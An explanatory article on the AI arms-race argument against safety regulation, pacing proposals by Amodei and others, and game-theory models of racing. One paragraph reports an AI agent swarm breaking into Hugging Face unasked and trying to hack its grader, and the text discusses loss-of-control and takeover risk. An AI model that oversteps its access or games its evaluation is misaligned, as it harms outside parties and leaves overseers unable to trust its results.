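# The AI arms-race argument against regulation, and the dispute over whether AI is a nuclear-scale threat

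## The three claims and the terms they use

The AI arms-race argument, or race argument for short, is the claim that a country should not restrain its own developers of artificial intelligence (AI), since a rival state may take the lead in the technology. The country is nearly always the United States and the rival China. American politicians and executives use the argument to oppose safety rules, which are legal duties on AI developers such as testing, incident reporting, outside audits or approval before release.

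The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by stating that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. The reasoning is that whoever has the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and collect the economic and military benefits. President Donald Trump tied this to regulation in a June 2026 executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), writing that America leads partly because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, has made a milder argument that, taken at his word, leaves room for careful regulation. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*, he warned that rushed regulation could hand China an advantage, but he also asked for a meeting with industry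 leaders to agree on safeguards.

People who want rules often answer that AI is a danger comparable to nuclear weapons. They worry about two kinds of disaster. One is misuse, such as a terrorist group designing a pathogen with an AI system's help. The other is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' wishes in ways that people cannot stop. Some think the worst cases amount to an existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed "existential risk to humanity" among the risk factors in the prospectus for its share offering, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban on developing AI that far surpasses people, with penalties comparable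 to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

Other critics think the nuclear comparison draws attention away from harms that people already feel or soon will: lost jobs, a wider gap between rich and poor, and lower incomes for writers, illustrators, musicians and other creative workers. They hold that these harms matter more than a possible catastrophe. That claim needs its own defense, because someone can accept that AI will cause some of these harms and still disagree about which matters more.

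### Models, chips and degrees of ability

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer adjusts by training the program on data. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so last year's frontier model may be unremarkable today. Most American frontier models run only on computers that the developer controls or rents. Customers send requests and get answers, and the developer can watch for misuse, change the safeguards or switch the model off.

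The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control, because anyone can download the model's parameters and run it, and nobody can recall the copies. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek publish many of their models this way. This complicates arguments about national rules, since a duty on American developers does not affect a Chinese model already stored on thousands of private machines.

Compute is the computing power, mainly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI. It matters particularly in the dispute because chips are physical, so a government can count them and stop them at a border, which it can hardly do with an idea or a file.

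Two further terms describe how capable a system is. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as skilled people. Superintelligence means an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Some definitions are stricter, such as the one in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, which requires machines to surpass people in every domain. There is no agreed test for either term, and people who look at the same systems disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reports that Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, questioned in September 2026 whether the technology now under development qualifies as AGI.

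Since that month "super intelligence" has also had a much broader official meaning in the United States. *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September that the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. A week later he ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order's full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new name the same scope as the existing definition of AI in federal law. That definition includes spam filters, because it covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals people have set, as Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super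 Intelligence"* (2026) explains.

When Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, spoke to the UN Security Council about the promise of SI, he meant AI in general. Trump gave Kratsios 60 days to propose a new legal definition. The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* quotes Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, calling the name "just marketing". The name also invites confusion, because Sanders and Casar want to ban superintelligence in the technical sense, while the executive order uses the term for all AI, including spam filters.

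### Safety rules and pacing

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities improve, and it goes further than most safety rules. A company can test every model, report every accident and let auditors in, and still train the next model as fast as its chips allow. Requiring approval before release is closer to pacing than those rules are, because a regulator who takes months to decide delays the public release, though the company may continue training internally in the meantime.

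The best-known plan for pacing comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access of the kind an employee has, so that someone independent can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expects this to need government support, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
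3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone. Amodei denies that pacing means halting training or technical progress. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, likewise said, "When we talk about ‘pacing’, we do not mean ‘stopping’." Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and evaluators to confirm that they have.

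The lead lawmakers behind three US state AI safety laws think that rules alone will not be enough. In September 2026 they called on the frontier companies to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework. In their letter, which the New York State Assembly (2026) published, they said coordinated pacing was probably the only mechanism that could prevent a catastrophe. Congress has passed no AI-specific safety law, and when the White House banned two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks in June 2026 over fears that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards, it had to rely on export-control law, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

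The race argument applies very differently to the two kinds of measure. A duty to report accidents takes some staff time. Pacing deliberately slows development, and it may reduce the lead if a rival does not slow down as well. A good argument against unilateral pacing can therefore be weak when applied to incident reports, but speakers on both sides often use the word "regulation" for both measures and shift from one to the other.

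### Races with and without a finish line

In an arms race, states compete to have superior armed forces or weapons. Unlike a sporting race, an arms race has no finish line. Each side's gains prompt the other to add more, and the contest can go on for as long as both can pay for it. Britain and Germany competed in building battleships from 1897 until the First World War ended the competition in 1914. After the war, several of the victors started another naval race, which the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped for a time.

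The Action Plan instead says that America must win in AI as it won the space race. The space race had something like a finish, when astronauts walked on the Moon in 1969, but whether AI has one is disputed. Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race*, asked what the two countries were supposed to be racing toward. In their view, machine learning, the branch of AI behind most recent progress, was a toolbox of methods for tasks as different as recognising objects in pictures and composing symphonies, and they could not see what "winning" at it would mean.

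One answer, recursive self-improvement, has become more common since then. Researchers use the term for AI systems helping to build their successors, which they now do, and Amodei wrote in September 2026 that the process was starting to happen across the industry. If the first country to let it run at full speed gains a permanent lead, the race has a finish line of a sort, and being a few months ahead could be worth almost any sacrifice. If rivals reach the same point half a year later and keep advancing, the race is open-ended, and being ahead in a particular month matters much less. Advocates of the race argument seldom say which outcome they expect, although the case for accepting large risks depends on it.

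Political scientists often explain arms races by the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so both arm. For example, the US government might fear a Chinese lead in AI, and so hurry its own developers along and tighten limits on chip exports. The Chinese government, seeing these steps but not the fear behind them, might take them as hostile and speed up its own programme. US officials would then see their fear confirmed, and both countries would have spent more without becoming safer. Under this theory, arming can still make sense when a rival really is aggressive or when a new technology makes a state's existing weapons obsolete. Whether it makes sense for the US to race therefore depends a great deal on what China is actually trying to do.

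Companies face a similar trap. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes its title from the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game theory puzzle in which each player does better by pressing on whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all held back. As The Decoder summarised it, the petition is about having the means to slow down if necessary, and its central point is that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Some of that pressure would exist even if there were no Chinese AI companies, because American companies are also racing one another.

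### How the claims combine

The race argument and the nuclear comparison can look like opposing cases for speed and caution, but they concern separate questions, and someone can accept either, both or neither. The race argument depends on AI being decisive, meaning that whoever leads in it gains great power over everyone else. The nuclear comparison depends only on AI being dangerous.

Trump treats AI as decisive and safe. The Straits Times reported that he told reporters in September 2026, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and dismissed the fear of machines taking over the world as a hoax. Jensen Huang, who heads the chip designer Nvidia, also considers the risks overblown. Nvidia sells the chips that a faster build-out of AI would require, which is a reason to check his judgement against other evidence but does not show that he is wrong.

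Amodei thinks AI is decisive and dangerous. In a January 2026 essay, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted at length, he ranked China second only to the United States in AI, named it as the country most likely to overtake, and wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". He accepts the main premise of the race argument but rejects its conclusion. He wants American companies to slow down together, and he wants tighter controls on chip exports and better protection against theft so that they can keep their lead. Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported his call. Fear of China therefore does not settle the question of restraint, which also depends on how large the lead is and whether it would survive a slower pace.

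Pascal and Hwang largely held neither view. They denied that AI was a strategic weapon and expected it to improve existing military equipment only step by step for the foreseeable future. Even so, they wanted the United States to stay ahead, and they worried about China's use of AI for surveillance. They wrote in 2019, when no AI system could carry out a long task on its own, so their forecast should be checked against what models have become able to do since. Burry, a more recent sceptic, doubted that AGI is here and suggested that talk of danger is useful "hype & puffery" for companies that plan to sell shares.

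A fourth combination is that AI is dangerous and leading the race brings no advantage. If a superintelligence would escape its builder's control, it hardly matters which country builds it, and the sensible aim is for nobody to build one. A ban like the one Sanders and Casar propose fits this view well.

Concern about jobs, inequality and creative work is compatible with all four positions. Quartz noted that Amodei's January essay listed labour upheaval and the concentration of wealth alongside bioterrorism and autocracy. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, backed "deliberate pacing" and at the same time called for a wider distribution of AI's benefits. Conflict arises only when legislators have time for one bill and must set priorities, or when a measure against one harm makes another worse.

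### A short chronology

- **2017:** China's government published a plan to make the country the world leader in AI by 2030.
- **2019:** The race theme had by now spread through Washington, where a commission reporting to Congress was warning about China's strengths in AI and the presidential candidate Andrew Yang spoke in a televised debate of "potentially losing the AI arms race".
- **2023:** Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that set the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.
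- **2025:** Trump revoked his predecessor's AI policy in January, published the Action Plan in July, and in December took aim at state AI laws with an order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).
- **Autumn 2026:** Amodei called on 12 September for a coordinated slowdown, several of his biggest competitors agreed with him, and Trump refused on the ground that the United States must keep its lead over China.

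## How a rival's progress becomes a case against rules

Chinese progress in AI does not by itself tell Americans whether to have safety rules, any more than a strong Chinese car industry tells them whether to have seat belts. Getting from the rival to the rules takes five premises, which speakers rarely set out together:

1. Leadership in AI decides national power.
2. The rival is close behind and is trying to win.
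3. Safety rules slow developers noticeably.
4. A country that loses ground cannot regain it.
5. The rival's victory would be worse than the harms of unregulated development.

The conclusion is that a country should not restrain its own developers. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) named this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that nations must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He summed it up as "win first, tidy up later". Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, tests three assumptions behind this belief: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that oversight seriously slows innovation, and that the country ends up safer on balance.

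### Taking the premises away one at a time

If leadership in AI is merely useful, as leadership in cars or medicines is, a country has a reason to keep its rules inexpensive to follow, but no reason to go without them. The American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) take roughly this view in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. They think a US lead is worth having, but point out that every advanced economy weighs technological leadership against the harms of unregulated markets, whether in prescription drugs or toxic chemicals, and they want the same for AI. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model would become military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter.

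The rival's closeness matters because a country that is years ahead can lose a few months and still lead. The rival's intentions matter less than most speakers assume, because a competitor that only wants better factory software may still overtake the leader if the leader slows down enough. Intentions do affect whether the competitor would slow down in return, so advocates of the argument must also assume, though they seldom say so, that the rival will not accept any restraint of its own. If both countries slowed down together and could check on each other, neither would have to give up its place.

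For the argument to work, safety rules must also delay a developer enough to change who leads. If reporting accidents takes a developer a week and its rival is six months behind, that delay cannot put the rival ahead, but a one-year halt to training could.

Most of the argument's urgency comes from the claim that a country that falls behind in AI can never catch up. If it could catch up, falling behind would mean a few years of lost sales and some military disadvantage. China has trailed the United States in AI for years without coming under American control. Advocates of the arms-race argument can reply that AI was too weak until now for a lead to be decisive, and that recursive self-improvement will make the leader's advantage grow.

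Someone could accept everything so far and still favour strict rules, if unregulated development is likely enough to end in a catastrophe that hits the winner too. The arms-race argument's advocate therefore has to compare how much a rule lowers the risk of catastrophe with how much it raises the risk that the rival takes the lead. The advocate also has to assume that the winner would control its AI. Bauschard asks why anyone should expect that control over an AI powerful enough to overwhelm every other source of national strength.

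None of these premises has to be certain. If a Chinese victory would be permanent and terrible, even a one-in-twenty chance that a rule would cause it might be too much, and critics have to answer that version of the argument. But the same reasoning also supports the other side. A one-in-twenty chance that unregulated development ends in disaster is just as hard to dismiss, so anyone arguing against rules on these grounds needs some estimate of both risks.

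### The argument in its advocates' words

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, argued against AI safety regulation by comparing harms. In a 2023 essay quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". He saw little harm to weigh against that risk, since he dismissed the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity as a category error.

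Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons, and that dictators could use it to conquer the world and control their own people completely. He also thinks every month of lead matters for safety, because two sides in a tight race will abandon caution for fear of each other. This is a good answer to people who treat racing and safety as opposites, since on his account a country needs a lead to have room to be careful. But the argument justifies building a lead, and someone persuaded by it could still want strict rules once the lead exists.

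In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. The commission was asking for public money and government direction. This is different from deregulation, because a government that paid for such a project could attach any safety conditions it liked.

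Both American parties believe that AI decides national power. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned that a country behind China on AI will fall behind "everywhere", from the economy to education. The parties agree less about what that belief means for regulation. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and "not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". According to Abiri, Democrats have tended to say that well-designed guardrails can help America lead.

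Vice President JD Vance took the argument abroad in February 2025, warning a summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also said that some authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armies and surveillance. He has also worried that an American pause for safety could leave people "enslaved" to Chinese AI. The White House's Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for removing barriers to innovation, cutting "red tape" and discouraging state regulation of AI.

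When Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered the armed forces to build AI into a variety of military systems, he wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what people intend. He didn't estimate either risk in that statement. Arbel and Tokson, who quote the order, treat it as part of the same shift toward deregulation, although it concerns the armed forces' own use of AI and not the law for private developers.

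After Sanders appeared on a panel with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for international cooperation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Taken literally, that is a reason for the United States to write a standard soon.

### Executive Order 14179 and the ten-year moratorium

In 2023, President Joe Biden signed an order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, directing officials to change policies that might hold back AI development and to draw up the Action Plan. The stated aim was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The White House called Biden's requirements "onerous" and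 a threat to American technological leadership.

On the day Trump revoked Biden's order, DeepSeek released R1, a model that alarmed many Americans because it came close to the best American models. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, said R1 showed how competitive the race was and that Biden's order had "hamstrung" American companies. His argument depended on both claims. R1 was good evidence that a Chinese company was close, but it gave no evidence that having to report test results had slowed an American one.

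The argument came close to a much larger success in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill. The head of a technology trade group called the moratorium "important in the race against China", and a lobbyist said that a fractured, state-by-state system would "only slow us down". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, and it never became law. A single federal law would relieve the burden that fifty sets of rules may well impose, but the moratorium would have blocked state rules without putting any federal safety law in their place. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws had much the same aim.

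Opponents of regulation had already used the argument in 2024 against a single bill, California's SB 1047, which would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Transformer reports that Andreessen's firm funded a website that urged Californians to contact their legislators and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his stated objection was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

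Officials in Beijing face a similar temptation. Abiri points to China's 2023 rules for generative AI, which produces text and images. The final version kept strict controls on content but dropped the draft's requirement that every service obtain a licence in advance. Abiri links the change to Chinese leaders' own talk of a contest between major powers.

### Amodei's case for spending the lead

Amodei used to make the race argument. In 2023 he told a Senate committee that a pause in American development would only give the power of AI to adversaries with different values. In his September 2026 essay, he still argues that a slowdown made little sense at the time, because the models were too simple for researchers to learn much from the extra time.

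Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that recursive self-improvement has made AI progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the software platform Hugging Face without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading their work. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

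Amodei still accepts most of the race argument. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes him as writing that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he wants tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and he asked Washington to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. He disagrees with Trump about what a lead over China is for, and wants to use some of the time it provides for safety. He thinks democracies can slow down by as much as they are ahead, but that Chinese projects will pass them if they slow down by more.

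The American lead may be too short to provide the extra time Amodei wants. He thinks another year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. In a sequel published in late November, he described American companies as rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). On those figures, slowing down within that lead would add a year at most. Adding two years would require a longer lead or a slowdown in China as well.

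Amodei's proposals for legislation are more modest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it. He asks Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a model that advances the frontier may help build the next one. If all work stopped during one wait, the delay would use up between one-sixth and one-half of the lead he describes. The real delay should be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models. But a company that produced several such models a year would have to wait several times, and a Chinese company would not. Anthropic now holds its own new models back from this kind of research for 14 days and has postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks.

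Critics have attacked the plan from opposite directions. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes pages about controlling AI but nothing about the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate and argues that by racing towards superintelligence to set a good example, the company draws its competitors into the race.

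### The replies from Trump and Beijing

Trump answered the September essay in a series of social media posts. Business Today's *Don't kill the Golden Goose* quotes him as saying that the United States leads every other country "by a lot" and that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres. He wrote that the only guardrails AI needed were a strong president and the "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" the government already had. So he rejects standing rules but keeps the power to intervene when he sees fit, as his administration did with its temporary ban on two Anthropic models in June. But a sudden ban also delays a developer, and if losing a few weeks could decide the race, it would not matter who ordered the delay.

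At the United Nations the following week, Trump called international oversight of AI a "globalist scheme", according to Roytburg (2026) in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*. Before the meeting, more than 20 mostly European countries' leaders had urged binding safety measures for advanced AI, but neither the United States nor China supported the measures. Some commentators sided with Trump, including Leavy (2026), who wrote in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that he thought the president's instincts were right.

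Chinese officials treated Amodei's plan as part of the contest. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called his essay a "Cold War playbook". Its editorial also argued that shutting China out would raise the risk of losing control of AI, as quoted in The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*.

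A state newspaper has its own reasons to object to chip controls, but it identified a real tension in Amodei's plan. He wants to lengthen the American lead by denying China chips, and he also wants China to join a worldwide slowdown. Lizzi C. Lee, an analyst at the Asia Society, asked what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricted China's access to computing power. A defender of the plan could say that a shortage of chips gives China more reason to accept limits, because it would expect to lose an unlimited race. Amodei called the possibility that China keeps going the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal.

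### How far ahead is far enough?

Trump's boast about leading "by a lot" is awkward for the race argument, which began from the fear that China is close. Advocates say America cannot risk slowing down if China is close, and that rules might throw away a precious lead if China is far behind. Anthropic used similar language in May 2026, before Amodei called for pacing, when it described the main task for America and its allies as avoiding "squandering our advantage". If a small lead and a large one both count against restraint, the argument no longer depends on the size of the lead.

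Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, pressed this objection in December 2026. During a visit to Washington, Qian heard from several people that tighter export controls would put the United States further ahead and so make it more comfortable with pacing. Qian asked how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Judging by American policy, the implicit answer was that more is always better. Amodei's essay is open to the same objection, since he wants to keep the lead "as large as possible" without saying how large would be enough.

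Qian then examines six beliefs that sustain the fear of China even though Chinese models consistently trail in tests. Three concern the inputs to AI (talent, electricity and data), and three concern its uptake (sales, the spread of open-weight models and adoption across the economy). Qian asks whether these factors would matter during an American slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for instance, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into useful computing, and a slowdown would not supply them. Some well-known researchers have returned to China, but of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked on AI at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

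Qian concludes that anxiety drives the demand for a bigger lead more than measurement does, and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of development. None of this proves that the present lead is big enough. An advocate of a bigger lead could reply that there is no threshold, because every additional month is worth something. That is a fair reply, but it turns the race argument into an ordinary weighing of trade-offs, in which a good enough safety rule may be worth losing a month of lead. It also means giving up the promise that rules will come once the lead is secure.

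### Who gains from the argument

Companies have invoked the Chinese threat for many purposes. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risks at the University of Cambridge, traced these uses in a 2026 paper with three co-authors, including Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. Much of its content also appeared in *Transformer*. The earliest cases predate the current AI boom. In 2017, according to *The New Yorker*, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

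The requests have grown since then. When the White House invited comments on its Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one for looser copyright limits on training data. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the armed forces, cited China when they urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI, and both won large contracts. A campaign fund that Andreessen's firm launched with Greg Brockman of OpenAI raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that the fund believes would help China gain superiority.

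Some of these companies want opposite things. Anthropic says America will stay ahead if it keeps its best chips from China, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. The history therefore shows that the same argument can support opposing policies. Nobody knows what Congress and two presidents would have done without the lobbying, so the history can't show how much it changed. The co-authors also grant that some advocates are sincere.

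The argument's premises about Chinese models, the effects of rules and the consequences of losing are true or false regardless of who profits from them. Excluding speakers with a stake in the outcome would also leave hardly anyone in the debate. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes the same charge against Amodei, arguing that strict rules would burden new companies more than Anthropic and that the outside evaluators he favours have financial and family ties to people at his company. Transformer discloses that its main funder also funded some of the organisations that shaped Biden's chip controls.

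A speaker's self-interest matters most when the audience has to take the speaker's word. Companies know far better than legislators how long a safety test takes, so their claim that a rule would be ruinous deserves little weight until they produce the figures. Altman's story of a secret Chinese project also had to be taken on trust, and one official eventually decided that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

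## What racing does to safety

Competitors in a hurry may take fewer precautions, so the danger of AI depends partly on how hard they are racing. The race argument leaves out this effect when it compares the danger of AI with the danger of losing. Researchers have studied the effect with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The best-known model is simple enough to work through by hand, and later models overturn some of its results.

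### A race between teams that skimp on precautions

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, described a race in which n teams try to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.
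4. The winner's AI works with probability s. With probability 1 − s it causes a disaster that hits everyone.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e (enmity) is how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Teams differ more in skill when μ is large, so a small cut in safety is less likely to change who wins.

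Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then face the same choice, and the task is to find a safety level from which no team would gain by departing alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. If everyone chooses s, each team wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s on average and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es and the team gains εes/μ.
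- With probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous by ε. This costs it ε/n.

The team has no reason to move when the gain equals the cost, so es/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(ne)

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. Five teams choose 0.2, and the risk is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety and the risk disappears.

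Cutting corners on safety leaves both teams worse off, because neither gains an advantage when the other does the same. In the two-team race with a safety level of 0.5, each team's average payoff is 0.25. If both had taken every precaution, each would still have won half the time, with no risk, and the average payoff would have been 0.5.

Nobody has measured μ or e for the United States and China, so none of these percentages is a forecast. The model also has one winner and one moment of danger, whereas real developers release one AI system after another, and a losing team could also cause a disaster. The general lesson is that more competitors and more hostility both reduce safety, even when every competitor understands the danger.

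### What rivals know about each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, better information makes a race more dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. Weak teams take the largest risks, since they can't win any other way.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, safety depends on the leader's margin over the runner-up, Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, which would give it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − e)s, where e is the fraction of the payoff it loses when a rival wins. The runner-up therefore prefers to lose as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. If the leader chooses more safety than that, the runner-up will undercut it, so a leader with a narrow margin can choose very little safety if it wants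 to stay ahead.

These are the risks of disaster that the formulas give for two teams:

| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row of the table, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. If teams do know their own, whether also seeing their rivals' makes the race safer depends on how hostile the teams are to each other and how much skill matters.

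This result assumes that the better performer always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead models a contest decided partly by luck. Its measure of decisiveness is how strongly a small lead in performance improves the odds of winning. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners improves a state's odds only slightly, and states don't do it much. Open knowledge of both sides' capabilities is then safer than secrecy, because a state that sees it is far behind stops taking desperate risks. Secrecy is safer only when decisiveness is high. In the plotted example, the switch comes at a decisiveness of 6, at which a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time.

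Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately expected hundreds of Soviet missiles by 1959. The United States built as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40. They picked their cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it, but in this one the United States raced hard while ahead because it believed it was behind. Exaggerated accounts of Chinese AI could have the same effect.

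### The frustrated laggard

In the models discussed so far, a race is more dangerous when it is close. In a preliminary paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found conditions under which a close race is safer. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time and decide in each period whether to deploy it or wait. A more powerful version is more likely to win the contest, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that waits until it has fully mastered the technology runs no risk of causing a disaster, but its rival may win first.

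A laggard that is hopelessly behind, or doesn't much mind losing, waits to deploy its AI. But a laggard that is fairly capable and hates to lose deploys at once, because it has some chance of winning now and expects a worse one later. If it caught up, it could get the same performance from a version it understood better, which would lower the risk to everyone. The leader may also hurry, to finish the race before the laggard causes an accident. Whether a longer lead makes the race safer therefore depends on whether the laggard responds by waiting or by deploying early.

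Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous. In one example with enmity at 0.3, both states hold back while one is ahead if deploying the most powerful version carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster. If the risk is below about 17%, both deploy it at every stage. An advance that cut the risk of each attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the chance that the race ends in disaster. Larger improvements eventually lower the overall risk, and less improvement is needed when enmity is high, because very hostile states would have deployed anyway. Safety research may therefore reduce risk less than hoped if nothing limits what developers do with the extra safety.

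### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Advocates of racing usually treat the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Some critics think it is closer to a stag hunt. In that game, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers the stag, but a hunter who waits for it while the other chases hares catches nothing.

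The difference is in what a country gets by racing while its rival holds back:

| What happens | Payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | Payoff in a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| You race alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| You hold back alone | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country should race even if it is certain its rival will hold back. In the stag hunt with these payoffs, it should hold back if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. Inspections and other ways of checking on a rival can therefore be enough to prevent a race in a stag hunt, but a prisoner's dilemma also requires penalties or some other change to the payoffs.

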